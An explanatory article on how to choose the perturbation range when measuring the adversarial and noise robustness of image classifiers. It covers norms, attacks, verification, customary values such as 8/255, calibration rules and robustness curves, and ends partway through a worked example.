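# How large a perturbation to use when measuring the robustness of a neural network

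## What a perturbation range is and why its size is hard to set

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as an image, and returns one label from a fixed list. Its accuracy is the share of test inputs it labels correctly. Its robustness concerns whether the label stays the same when the input changes a little, whether through sensor noise, compression or an attack. To measure robustness, an evaluator adds changes, called perturbations, to the test inputs and records whether the output changes. Every such measurement needs a perturbation range, written ε, which is the largest change to an input that the robustness metric allows.

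The range strongly affects the result, but there is no general rule for choosing it. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) remarked on this in *DeepFool*, when they needed a value of ε for a standard attack. Ten years later, *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) still described the sizes in the literature as chosen arbitrarily for each data set. Neglect may be part of the reason, but most of the difficulty is geometric and appears even in a classifier simple enough to solve by hand.

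### Inputs, boundaries and distances

An image is a list of numbers. A 32-by-32-pixel colour image, the format of the widely used CIFAR-10 data set, has 3,072 numbers, so it is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. A classifier divides that space into regions, one or more for each label. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted label changes.

Measuring how far an input lies from the boundary requires a norm, which is a way of measuring length. The two most common are ℓ2 and ℓ∞. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each coordinate. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change in any single coordinate, so for an image, an ℓ∞ limit of ε means that no pixel value may change by more than ε. The inputs within ε of a given input form a ball around it, which is round in ℓ2 and a cube in ℓ∞.

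These norms rank perturbations differently. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing one value in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.5 gives a perturbation of size 0.5 in both norms. Changing all 3,072 values by 0.01 gives a slightly larger perturbation in ℓ2, about 0.55, but a much smaller one in ℓ∞, 0.01. A perturbation range is therefore incomplete without a norm. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, counts both the norm and the radius as part of the specification of robustness.

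*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes two common ways to score robustness. The first is to fix ε and measure how badly the network does inside the ball. Counting errors gives robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly under every perturbation within ε. The second is to find the smallest perturbation that makes the network misclassify a given input x. The size of that perturbation is the boundary distance, d(x), which is 0 if the network already misclassifies x. An input counts towards robust accuracy at ε exactly when d(x) is larger than ε, so the boundary distances of all test inputs determine robust accuracy at every range, which is the idea behind a robustness curve.

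"Sensitivity" has several meanings in machine learning. Here it always means decision-boundary sensitivity, which is how small a change to a given input can alter the predicted class. A shorter boundary distance means higher sensitivity.

*Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (Wang, Webb and Rainforth, 2019) distinguishes three common definitions of a misclassified perturbed input. The prediction must differ from the prediction on the original input, from the correct label of the original input, or from the correct label of the perturbed input. The third definition is probably the one we care about, but nobody has labelled the perturbed inputs. Robust accuracy and d(x) use the second. This is harmless as long as the perturbation doesn't change the true class, but it becomes a problem when the range is large enough to include perturbations that do.

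### Attack, noise and proof

A perturbation range defines which perturbations are allowed. In any real input space there are far too many to try them all, so a test also needs a method for choosing among them, called the probe. There are three kinds of probe.

An attack searches for the worst case. The standard one, projected gradient descent, repeatedly nudges the input in the direction that most increases the network's loss and pulls it back into the ball whenever it leaves. A successful attack proves that the network is not robust at that input, but when an attack fails, a better one might still succeed, so accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) notes that a stronger attack causes more misclassifications and brings this bound closer to the true value. According to *RobustBlack* (2024),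 computing the true value is NP-hard for balls of this kind even when the network has a single layer, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

Tests with random noise estimate the probability of failure by drawing perturbations from a probability distribution and counting how often the prediction is wrong. Gaussian noise adds an independent, normally distributed change to each coordinate. It has no largest perturbation, so the standard deviation σ serves as the range.

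A verifier is a program that analyses a network's arithmetic to try to prove that no perturbation within ε changes a correct prediction. The proof can fail even when no such perturbation exists, so the share of inputs proved robust is only a lower bound on robust accuracy. *RobustBench* (2020), a standardised benchmark for defended networks, reports that this bound is often far too low, especially if the network was trained without regard to certification. Carlini and colleagues point out that the guarantee also holds only for the inputs the verifier checked, not for the new inputs a deployed system will receive.

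Attacks and proofs both estimate robust accuracy, attacks from above and proofs from below. Tests with random noise measure how often a network is right under random perturbations. Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a network that reads medical scans. Suppose that it withstands every admissible perturbation on 80% of the scans, but random noise from the imaging equipment often fools it on the other 20%. A second network gives the right answer for 95% of random perturbations overall, but withstands the worst case on far fewer scans. The first network has the higher robust accuracy, but the second is better for a hospital whose only problem is noisy scanners.

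### A linear classifier, worked in full

Suppose a classifier takes an input x with two coordinates and computes the score f(x) = w·x + b, where w is a list of weights and b is a constant. It returns one label if the score is positive and the other if it is negative, so its decision boundary is the line where the score is zero. In this example, w = (3, 4), b = −4.5, and the classifier correctly labels the input x = (1, 1), which has a score of 3 + 4 − 4.5 = 2.5.

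The shortest way to the boundary runs at right angles to it, along w, and its length is

d = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂,

where ‖w‖₂ is the Euclidean length of w. In this case ‖w‖₂ = 5, so d = 2.5/5 = 0.5. One can check this by subtracting (0.3, 0.4), a perturbation of length 0.5, from the input. The result is (0.7, 0.6), with a score of 2.1 + 2.4 − 4.5 = 0.

An attack in the ℓ2 norm fails at any ε below 0.5 and succeeds at any ε above 0.5.

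Noise behaves more gradually. If each coordinate receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the score changes by a weighted sum of normal variables, which is again normal, with mean zero and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂. The prediction flips when this change exceeds 2.5 in the downward direction. The probability of that is

P(flip) = Φ(−d/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Only the ratio of boundary distance to noise level matters. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use the same relation in the other direction, to read the boundary distance of a linear model off its error rate in noise.

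The table gives the flip probability at three noise levels for the classifier above and for a second classifier whose boundary is twice as far from the same input.

| Noise level σ | Flip probability, d = 0.5 | Flip probability, d = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 3 in 10 million | practically zero |
| 0.5 | about 16% | about 2% |
| 5 | about 46% | about 42% |

The second classifier is the more robust of the two, but only the middle row makes this easy to see. At σ = 0.1 both look perfect, and a test with 10,000 random draws has roughly a 0.3% chance of producing even one flip on the weaker classifier. At σ = 5 both are close to 50%, the same as guessing. In general, every network looks perfect when the range is far below the boundary distance and close to guessing when it is far above. Under an attack, a range that large gives results worse than guessing, because the attack needs only one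 bad point in the ball, and robust accuracy falls towards zero. Consistent with this, *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) compared worst-case and probabilistic measures at several radii, and the smaller radius gave the higher score in every setting.

The useful range depends on what one wants to measure. The middle row is the right choice for somebody who wants to rank the two classifiers. An engineer whose camera adds noise of σ = 0.1 should test at 0.1, and the near-perfect score there is accurate and useful even though it doesn't distinguish the classifiers. Somebody who worries about very rare failures may be better off not using random draws at all. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion times, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

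A large range can also make the original label wrong, whereas the formula in the linear example assumes that the label stays correct for every perturbed input. With pixel values between 0 and 1, noise of σ = 5 destroys the picture, so no answer is correct. Much smaller perturbations can also cause this problem. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) finds that CIFAR-10 images perturbed within the customary ℓ∞ range of 8/255 look like the originals, but at 32/255 the changes are clearly visible and often alter the true class. A network that changes its answer on such an image may well be right, but the metric still counts the change as an error.

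Similar limits apply in work with a different aim. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses verification to find circuits, small parts of a network that reproduce the behaviour of the whole throughout a neighbourhood of an input. A neighbourhood that is too small gives trivial circuits, while one that is too large includes inputs that no longer resemble anything in the data.

### Why a size does not carry over

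A perturbation range that was informative in one evaluation works in the next only when the norm, the input dimension, the data and the probe all stay roughly the same.

**Norm.** The distance from an input to a linear boundary in ℓ∞ is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) proves the corresponding formula for every ℓp norm. In the worked example, the ℓ∞ distance is 2.5/7, or about 0.36, compared with 0.5 in ℓ2. The ratio between the two distances depends on the weights. They are equal if the classifier uses only one coordinate, while the ℓ∞ distance is smaller by a factor of √n if it weights n coordinates equally. Converting a range from one norm to the other therefore requires knowing the network's weights or, for a nonlinear network, the direction of its boundary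 near each input.

**Input dimension.** If the ℓ2 distance stays at 0.5 and the weights are spread equally, the ℓ∞ distance shrinks as the number of coordinates grows. It is about 0.35 with two coordinates and about 0.009, or 2.3/255, with the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image. With the 150,528 coordinates of a 224 by 224 colour image, it is about 0.0013, a third of one step on the usual 255-step scale. The distance shrinks because an attack can choose the sign of each coordinate's change so that the small effects on the score add up.

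Random noise is not aligned with the directions that most affect a model's output, so most of its length has little effect. In n dimensions, a Gaussian perturbation typically has length σ√n, but its effect on a linear score depends on σ alone. Ford and colleagues calculate that, on CIFAR-10, a linear model with a 1% error rate under noise of σ = 0.1 has its boundary at distance 0.23, while the noise typically has length 5.54. The noisy images are therefore more than 20 times farther away than the nearest error. An attack with a range of 5.54 would easily break this model, while random noise of length 0.23 would cause almost no errors.

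Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, measured this gap on a linear classifier trained to tell handwritten fours from fives, using images of 784 pixels scaled to length 1. The smallest perturbation that flipped a prediction had an average length of 0.08. Random perturbations had to reach a length of 0.97 before 1% of them flipped it, close to the linear formula's prediction of 0.08 × √784 / 2.33 = 0.96. For comparison, the average distance from an image to the nearest image of the other digit was 0.72. At a range of 0.5, an attack would therefore flip almost every prediction, while random noise would flip almost none.

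Neural networks do not have flat boundaries, but these figures extend to them surprisingly well. Franceschi and colleagues show that the √n scaling still holds when the boundary is only approximately flat near the input, and their estimate matched the measured noise robustness of VGG-19, a deep image classifier, on 200 images from the large ImageNet collection. Ford and colleagues compared noise error rates with attack distances for several networks and found most test images close to the linear prediction. Individual images can be far from it, though. For one photograph of a panda, 0.1% of the noisy copies at σ = 0.08 received the label "miniature poodle", which implies a boundary at a distance of 0.246. An attack aimed at that label crossed the boundary at 0.189, and an attack that could aim at any label succeeded at 0.024.

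*How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) observes that adversarial points can fill so little of an ℓ2 ball that random sampling cannot estimate their share. A noise test can therefore find no errors at the same radius where an attack succeeds, even when both tests work correctly.

Two attacks can give different estimates of the perturbation size needed to fool the same network. In *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019), a new ℓ2 attack on a defended network for handwritten digits had a median perturbation size of 1.15, compared with 3.24 for an established attack. At a range of 2, the new attack would fool the network on more than half of the images, and the established attack on fewer than half.

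A perturbation range that suits handwritten digits is a poor guide to the range needed for ImageNet. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated boundary distances as a fraction of each image's own length, which removes the most obvious differences of scale. The average was 0.20 for a small convolutional network on handwritten digits and 0.0019 for GoogLeNet on ImageNet, about a hundred times smaller. A relative range of 0.02 would be a tenth of the first average and about ten times the second, so the digit network would look perfect and GoogLeNet would look broken. Within each data set, the two networks they tested differed by less than a factor of two. The networks date from 2015, and the ImageNet images also have more dimensions, so the figures cannot separate the effect of content from that of image size.

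### Ways of setting the range

Some researchers set the range empirically, by taking a value from earlier work, judging by eye which perturbations are still acceptable, or tuning the size until the results are informative. Others set it from the data, by measuring the distance between data points with different labels and deriving the range from it. Others set it from the boundary, by estimating d(x) for the network under test and scaling the range to the estimate. Still others set it by proof, using a verifier to search for the critical ε, the largest range for which the verifier can prove that the prediction for a given input stays correct.

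## How ranges are chosen empirically

Evaluators who set the range empirically usually reuse a value from earlier papers, judge which changes a person would accept, borrow a value from a different kind of test, or adjust the range until it has some chosen effect. These methods overlap. For example, the best-known value that papers reuse started as a judgement about what people can read.

### The customary values

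Most work on small images uses an ℓ∞ range of 0.3 for MNIST, a set of 28-by-28 greyscale images of handwritten digits, or 8/255 for CIFAR-10. Both ranges are for pixel values between 0 and 1.

The MNIST value goes back to *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which introduced the fast gradient sign method, an attack that raises or lowers every pixel by ε in a single step, in whichever direction increases the network's loss. The paper used ε = 0.25 on MNIST and justified it in a footnote, on the grounds that MNIST images are almost binary, each pixel means ink or no ink, and people can still read the digits after changes of that size.

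The same reasoning works for 0.3. An ink pixel can fall from 1 to 0.7 and a blank one can rise from 0 to 0.3, which still leaves a clear gap of 0.4. The reasoning fails only at 0.5, where an attack could turn every pixel the same grey. The ink argument therefore gives an upper limit, but no reason to choose one value below it over another.

Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that a classifier of photographs should not react to changes smaller than 1/255, the step between pixel values in an 8-bit image, because the camera or file format rounds them away. In their example, an attack with ε = 0.007 made GoogLeNet label a picture of a panda as a gibbon. They matched that value to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after the network rescales the pixels. This argument doesn't support ε = 8/255, which is eight steps.

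In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made 0.3 the standard range for MNIST and 8/255 the standard for CIFAR-10. They used these ranges to train networks on attacked images, a method called adversarial training. They then published the networks and invited others to break them, which gave researchers working on attacks or defences a reason to use the same ranges. RobustBench now ranks CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2, and ImageNet networks at 4/255 in ℓ∞.

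Formal verification researchers have a different convention. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* describes its neighbourhood sizes as either common in earlier verification work, particularly an annual competition, or chosen empirically to balance a circuit's size against its robustness. The results in its main text use ℓ∞ ranges of 0.01 for MNIST, a thirtieth of the customary attack range for that dataset, and 0.015 for CIFAR-10, about half the customary range. For a set of traffic signs, the range is 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about a quarter of the step between adjacent 8-bit values, so the neighbourhood contains no other 8-bit image.

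Such small ranges are practical because proofs over larger neighbourhoods take longer. On MNIST, finding a provably robust circuit took about 10 minutes at 0.01 and 28 minutes at 0.05, for a network with only 31 neurons. Saving time is a good reason to use a small range, but it is unrelated to the size of the perturbations that the network will meet.

### What a person would accept

In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a Suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Strassel and colleagues (2022) think 8/255 is unrealistically large, although it is often defended on the grounds that the perturbed images closely resemble the originals. They report that at 8/255, simple detection algorithms and human observers can almost always identify images altered by AutoAttack, the collection of attacks that RobustBench runs. Other attacks succeeded about as often and were much harder to detect. They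 also found that attacked images became easier to detect at higher resolutions, so they doubt that results on CIFAR-10 carry over to larger photographs.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, raised a different concern about 8/255. They trained a network to about 74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at this value, and projected that accuracy would level off near 90% with larger networks and more data. They then showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best network, and estimated that human performance also levels off near 90%, because some of the images no longer show what their label says. The study was small, and images that fool a strong network are probably more ambiguous than most. But if the estimate is roughly right, 100% is the wrong target for this benchmark, and a network at 90% may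 have few real errors left.

These results probably don't conflict much. An attacked image can resemble the original at a glance and still have a visible texture that reveals the attack, and a few images that were already hard to recognise can become unrecognisable. An evaluator who worries about attacks escaping notice should use a smaller range, based on the evidence from Lorenz and his co-authors. An evaluator who only needs the label to stay correct can use 8/255 for most images, though apparently not all.

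A range in a single norm also doesn't fully determine how visible the perturbations are. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) studied attacks with a limit on the ℓ1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values. Such an attack can concentrate its changes in a few pixels or spread them thinly. The researchers kept the ℓ1 limit fixed and added a cap on the change to any single pixel value. On ImageNet, a cap of 4/255 lowered one attack's success rate against a standard network only from 89% to 85%, while a learned measure of visual difference fell by 68%. They note that this measure doesn't show what people would notice, but the capped and uncapped perturbations still changed the images in very different ways.

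*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) raises a more basic objection. Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they have to preserve. Some must produce an image that nobody can tell from the original, some only need to keep its content or avoid suspicion, and some face no restriction at all. Someone uploading a pirated film, for instance, can distort it visibly as long as people still want to watch it. They found few realistic situations in which an attacker would have to stay inside a small ball around a given image. If they are right, a more accurate estimate of what people can see would not make the range much more realistic.

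Domain knowledge gives a more reliable range when an engineer can measure the physical source of the perturbation, such as camera noise or the loss from a compression format. The range doesn't depend on the network, and anyone with the same equipment can check it.

### Borrowing a range from an attack

An evaluator who changes the type of perturbation but keeps the same range of sizes may test very little. *NCCR* (Pu, Song and Wang, 2025), an unreviewed preprint, proposes a metric called the neuron cover change rate, which measures how much the outputs of a network's neurons change when random noise is added to an input. The paper treats a network with a low score as robust. The method needs no attack, so it is quick and the result doesn't depend on how good an attack is.

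They tested the metric on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using three networks for each: one with ordinary training and two with versions of adversarial training. They limited the Gaussian noise to 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. They give no reason for either limit, but these are the customary attack ranges. They also don't give the standard deviation of the noise.

The reported accuracies show how these ranges change when noise replaces an attack. The two adversarially trained networks had very similar results under attack, and the table includes only one of them.

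| Inputs | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, adversarially trained | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed | 99.17% | 98.53% | 95.01% | 87.14% |
| Under attack | 0% | 94.20% | 0% | 47.32% |
| With random noise | 85.32% | 97.70% | 93.49% | 87.08% |

On CIFAR-10, the noise lowers the ordinary network's accuracy by 1.5 percentage points and the adversarially trained network's by less than 0.1. Ranking the two by accuracy in noise would still put the ordinary network first, even though the attack fools it on every image.

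In a linear classifier with weights w, an attack that moves every pixel by ε in the worst direction changes the score by ε‖w‖₁. Uniform noise between −ε and ε changes it by a random amount with standard deviation ε‖w‖₂/√3. If all n weights have the same size, the ratio of the two is √(3n), which is 96 for the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image. Noise limited to 8/255 then has about the same effect as an attack limited to a twelfth of one pixel step (1/255). To match the full attack, the noise would need an ε of about 3, but pixel values only run from 0 to 1, so a larger range can't make up the difference in this example.

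Neuron outputs shift a little even when the label stays the same, so NCCR can distinguish networks at a range where accuracy can't. In the experiment, the ordinary network scored clearly higher than the other two on both data sets. But the two adversarially trained networks differ by only 0.13 points under attack on CIFAR-10 and by about half a point on MNIST, so the comparison shows only that NCCR separates adversarially trained networks from ordinary ones, in two architectures and at one range each. The score also doesn't involve the decision boundary, so it can't be used to tell when the range is much too small or much too large.

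That second problem shows up when Pu and colleagues apply the metric to backdoors. In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with the training data so that the network gives the attacker's chosen label whenever a trigger appears in the image. Pu and colleagues trained a network with a white 5-by-5-pixel square in the corner as the trigger, and it gave the attacker's label to 98.09% of the images with the square. They then compared 1,000 ordinary test images with copies that contained the square.

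At ε = 8, on a scale of 0 to 255, images with the trigger had a lower average NCCR than clean images, so they were more robust by that metric. At ε = 256 the order was reversed. The paper's plausible explanation is that the network is very confident about the trigger, so small noise changes little, but noise strong enough to destroy the trigger also removes the reason for the prediction.

The larger range makes sense for finding backdoors, because the aim is to destroy the trigger and see what changes. With strong noise, the method detected four kinds of backdoor on two data sets almost perfectly. The larger range makes much less sense for measuring robustness, because noise of 256 exceeds the whole pixel scale and no label is correct any more. The two ranges therefore give opposite results for which images are more robust, and only the result at ε = 8 is about images that still show something.

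### Adjusting the range until it has an effect

Some perturbations have no customary range. Otte, Yang and Oswan (2024), in *Data-driven Verification of DNNs for Object Recognition*, tested a network that marks railway tracks in pictures taken from the front of a train. Their perturbations included rain, fog, blur and noise, each with its own settings. They measured performance by overlap, the area shared by the predicted and true tracks divided by the total area they cover. They then used an optimiser to search for the sequence of six perturbations, out of twelve, that would reduce overlap the most.

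Without limits, the optimiser could succeed by turning the contrast down to zero, and the engineers would learn nothing. So they tested each setting in turn, trying a series of values on the whole data set, and set the limit at the value that lowered the average overlap by about 1%. This simple rule puts rain and blur on a common scale even though no norm compares them naturally.

Limits based on a perturbation's average effect can still allow much larger effects on some pictures. When Otte and colleagues' optimiser combined perturbations that each respected these limits, the average loss of overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.08 in some groups of pictures to 0.65 in night scenes and tunnels. A change in brightness that barely matters for the average picture can make a dark one useless, and they had to switch off the brightness perturbation for several groups, including night scenes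 and tunnels, because it still produced trivial counterexamples.

*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* calibrates to the success of an attack instead. Its measure is

η(ε) = 1 − (robust accuracy at ε) / (ordinary accuracy),

and the rule is to find the ε at which η is 10%. For a model with 90% ordinary accuracy, that is the range at which robust accuracy falls to 81%. The search starts with a guess, has an exact solver determine which test inputs can be attacked within that range, and corrects the guess until η is close enough to the target. The exact solver matters here, because it means that the result doesn't depend on the quality of an attack.

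The reason for the 10% target is that an attacker wants to do a lot of damage without being noticed. The paper cites detectors that catch more than 80% of attacks on images and up to 98% on tabular data. A range with a low success rate should keep the perturbations small enough to stay realistic. This argument supports a low target, but not 10% over 5% or 20%, and the detection rates come from other studies rather than from tests on this paper's perturbations.

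Shirian and colleagues used a looser version of the same idea. For adversarially trained networks, they chose ℓ1 limits at which the attacks neither almost always failed nor almost always succeeded, because only a middling range distinguishes classifiers, as the linear example in the previous section shows. These limits vary a lot, from 2 and 4 for one CIFAR-10 network to 4 and 12 for two others, so Shirian and colleagues interpret the additional limits only within each network and never pool them.

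### What tuning builds into the score

Choosing the perturbation size to produce a fixed effect can hide the difference that an evaluator wants to measure. Take the two linear classifiers from the previous section, with boundaries at distances 0.5 and 1, and suppose the rule is to increase Gaussian noise until 16% of predictions flip. The rule gives σ = 0.5 for the first classifier and σ = 1 for the second, and both score 84% because the rule fixes the score in advance. Their difference in robustness now appears only in the values of σ, so an evaluator who reports only the accuracies omits it.

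The railway test avoids the extreme form of this problem because it sets limits by varying one setting at a time, but scores the network on combinations of settings. Even so, if the engineers retrained the network to cope better with blur, the same rule would allow more blur in the next test. The improved network would face harder pictures than the old one, and its score might not improve. Testing both networks with the old limits would solve this.

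The decision-tree paper does something similar from the start. It calibrates the range on an ordinary random forest, a group of decision trees that vote, and then uses that range for every robust training method so that their scores are comparable. The range still depends on the reference model. On three of the four data sets shown, it tended to shrink as the reference trees got deeper, while the number of trees seemed to matter little. Two studies that applied the same 10% rule to forests of different depth would therefore get different ranges for the same data.

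If the attack used for calibration can miss adversarial inputs, the range also depends on the attack. For each combination of network, attack and ℓ1 limit, Shirian and colleagues select the tightest cap at which the attack keeps at least 95% of its uncapped success rate. For one adversarially trained ImageNet network, this rule gave a cap of 4/255 with one attack and no cap with another. Without a cap, the first attack had succeeded on only 44 of 731 images (6%), so a cap would be rejected if it reduced the number of successes by just three.

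The uncapped attack can also be a poor baseline. Against a standard vision transformer, one attack succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and on 78.75% with a cap of 32/255. Every perturbation that satisfies the cap is also available without it, so the uncapped attack must have missed some that work. The rule selected 4/255, where the attack succeeded on 67.25% of images. That is higher than the uncapped rate but only 85% of the best rate, so 4/255 would have failed the 95% test if the best rate had been the baseline.

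The percentage in the rule is itself a convention. Shirian and her co-authors repeated the selection with two other percentages, without running new attacks. The table gives the median cap for each percentage.

| Share of attack success to keep | Standard networks (18 settings) | Adversarially trained networks (8 settings) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8/255 | 32/255 |
| 95% | 8/255 | 64/255 |
| 99% | 32/255 | no cap |

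Raising the requirement from 90% to 95% doesn't change the median cap for standard networks, but doubles it for adversarially trained ones. At 99%, there is no cap for the adversarially trained networks. Some of the jump comes from the coarse list of caps, which doubles at each step up to 64/255 and then has only "no cap" left. There are also only eight settings. Still, all three percentages sound reasonable, and readers who saw only one would get a rather different idea of how much these attacks rely on large changes to single pixels, depending on which one it was.

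Because authors are free to choose the range, they can pick the value that makes their result look best. They can do this without meaning to mislead, by trying a few ranges and keeping the one that shows a clear difference. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* shows how much a result can depend on this choice. It compares circuits that a verifier has proved robust with circuits that an ordinary sampling method finds, where "robust" means that the circuit's output stays close to the full network's output throughout the neighbourhood. On MNIST, 46.0% of the sampled circuits were robust at a range of 0.005, 19.2% at 0.010 and none at 0.050. The proved circuits were robust at every range by construction.

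The new method does better at every range tested, but its advantage varies from 54 to 100 percentage points. The main text uses 0.010, which gives neither the largest nor the smallest advantage, and the appendix reports the other values. A range of 0.050 would show a large gap in robustness, but the circuits would be rather useless because the proved circuits at that range contained on average almost 29 of the network's 31 neurons.

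Publishing the other values, as this paper does, is probably the best protection against a lucky or convenient choice. Fixing the rule in advance also helps. Shirian and her co-authors selected their caps before running the follow-up experiments and didn't change them afterwards, so the follow-up results couldn't influence the range, although 95% is still a convention.

### The case for a fixed range

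A fixed range makes a robustness claim easier to test, which helps explain why many researchers prefer one even when its justification is weak. The range can be part of a threat model, which is a statement of what an attacker knows, wants and can do. Carlini and colleagues ask researchers who propose defences to state their threat model precisely, so that others can test the claim. "No change of up to 8/255 per pixel fools this network on these images" is precise, and one counterexample refutes it. If the range depends on the network, the claim does too, and it becomes hard to say what would count as a counterexample.

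A network that fails at 8/255 on images whose labels are still correct will also fail against many stronger attackers, because an attacker with more freedom can usually make the small changes too. Failing the test is therefore informative even though, as Gilmer et al. object, real attackers don't stay inside small balls. Passing it is not enough for security, so their objection is much stronger against anyone who presents a high score at 8/255 as evidence that a deployed system is safe.

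Fixed ranges also let readers compare results across papers, which they couldn't do if each paper adjusted the range to its own network. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the network that Madry et al. trained in 2017 had a robust accuracy below 50%, and the best network from Bartoldson et al. reached about 74% seven years later. Attacks improved in the meantime, so the gain is, if anything, larger than the difference between these figures.

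A fixed range also takes no computation to find. The search for a 10% success rate on decision trees needed an exact solver at every step, with a limit of 12 hours per run, and the time grew steeply with the depth and number of trees. Using smaller forests made the search 10 to more than 1,000 times faster, but someone still has to choose a smaller forest that gives a good estimate. An exact search of this kind is usually infeasible for large neural networks.

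A perturbation limit other than 8/255 would work just as well for comparing networks if everybody used it, and a limit based on a real attacker or sensor would make a better threat model. A robustness result applies only to the range tested, and the ranking of two networks can reverse when the range changes.

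## One threshold or a whole curve

An evaluator who has no good reason to prefer one range can test a network at many ranges and plot the results. For example, network A might have half of its test inputs at a boundary distance of 1/255 and half at 12/255, in ℓ∞, while network B has all of its inputs at 6/255. At a range of 4/255, A's robust accuracy is 50% and B's is 100%. At 8/255, A's is still 50%, but B's is zero. An evaluator who tests at only one range would therefore choose B at 4/255 but A at 8/255.

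A robustness curve plots robust error against ε. Its height is

R(ε) = the share of test inputs with d(x) ≤ ε,

which makes it the cumulative distribution of the boundary distances. It starts at the network's ordinary error rate and can only rise from there. A's curve jumps to 50% at 1/255 and to 100% at 12/255. B's jumps from 0 to 100% at 6/255, which is where the two curves cross and the ranking changes.

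For real networks, the distances usually come from attacks, which can only overestimate them, so the measured curve lies on or below the true one. The gap may differ between networks.

Such curves used to be rare. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, counted 22 papers on adversarial robustness at three large machine learning conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve gave results for a single range and five for a few. The other five gave results for many ranges, but three of those studied randomised smoothing, a defence that produces a distance for every input anyway.

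### Rankings that change with the range

Risse and his co-authors computed curves for small convolutional networks that other researchers had trained and published. The table shows the robust error (lower is better) of five of them on CIFAR-10 at three ℓ∞ ranges. One network had ordinary training, one had adversarial training, and one was trained to minimise a provable bound on its loss. Another combined adversarial training with a penalty for boundaries too close to the training images, and the last used a similar penalty for two norms at once.

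| Training method | Error at 1/255 | Error at 4/255 | Error at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60% | 99% | 100% |
| Adversarial training | 38% | 68% | 92% |
| Provable bound | 43% | 57% | 73% |
| Margin penalty + adversarial training | 42% | 63% | 84% |
| Two-norm margin penalty | 54% | 74% | 91% |

Adversarial training is the best of the four robust methods at 1/255, third at 4/255 and last at 8/255. It is last by only one percentage point, but it goes from 5 points ahead of the provable bound at 1/255 to 19 points behind it at 8/255. All three ranges are within what researchers commonly used for CIFAR-10 at the time.

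The table is out of date. Its best network classifies 27% of the images correctly at 8/255, while Bartoldson et al. reached about 74% four years later. Croce and colleagues, who published the network with the margin penalty and adversarial training, also optimised it for a range of 2/255, so the last column tests it at four times that range. Stronger networks, mostly trained for the customary range, might keep a more stable order.

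The ranking of networks seems to depend on the range of perturbation sizes used. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, evaluated 20 defended networks for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, most of them from RobustBench. They ranked the networks with AutoAttack at ten ranges. In ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places. In ℓ∞, all 10 ImageNet networks moved by at least two.

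Some of these changes in ranking are probably harmless. At very small ranges the ranking is close to a ranking by ordinary accuracy, and at very large ones nearly all networks score close to zero, so a few images can decide several places. The CIFAR-10 networks also differ in their training, and only four were trained for ℓ2 alone. In one pair whose ℓ2 curves cross, one network had adversarial training for ℓ∞ and the other for three norms together. The first leads by 70% to 59% at the customary ℓ2 range of 0.5 but falls behind at larger ranges. In ℓ∞, Scionis and colleagues report only one pair that changes order beyond the customary range. Someone who compares networks built for the same norm, at ranges near the usual one, will probably see fewer reversals than they would expect from the headline numbers.

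In theory, the order of two classifiers can change any number of times as the range grows. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two finite sets of ranges with no range in common, there are two classifiers and a data distribution such that one classifier has the lower robust error at every range in the first set and the other does at every range in the second.

A small example shows why. Suppose we want the first classifier to be more robust at ranges 1 and 3, and the second at 2 and 4. The inputs are points on a line. The first classifier gives label 0 to every point left of −4 and label 1 to every point right of it, and the second does the same at 4. All inputs with true label 0 lie left of −4, and all inputs with true label 1 lie right of 4, so both classifiers label every unperturbed input correctly.

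The inputs labelled 0 can be close to the first cut, but they are more than 8 away from the second, which is farther than any perturbation range in the example. The reverse holds for the inputs labelled 1. Each classifier's robust error therefore depends only on its own group of inputs, and we can place the two groups independently. Seven equally likely inputs are enough. We place two at distance 1.5 from the first cut and two at 3.5, and one at distance 0.5 from the second cut and two at 2.5.

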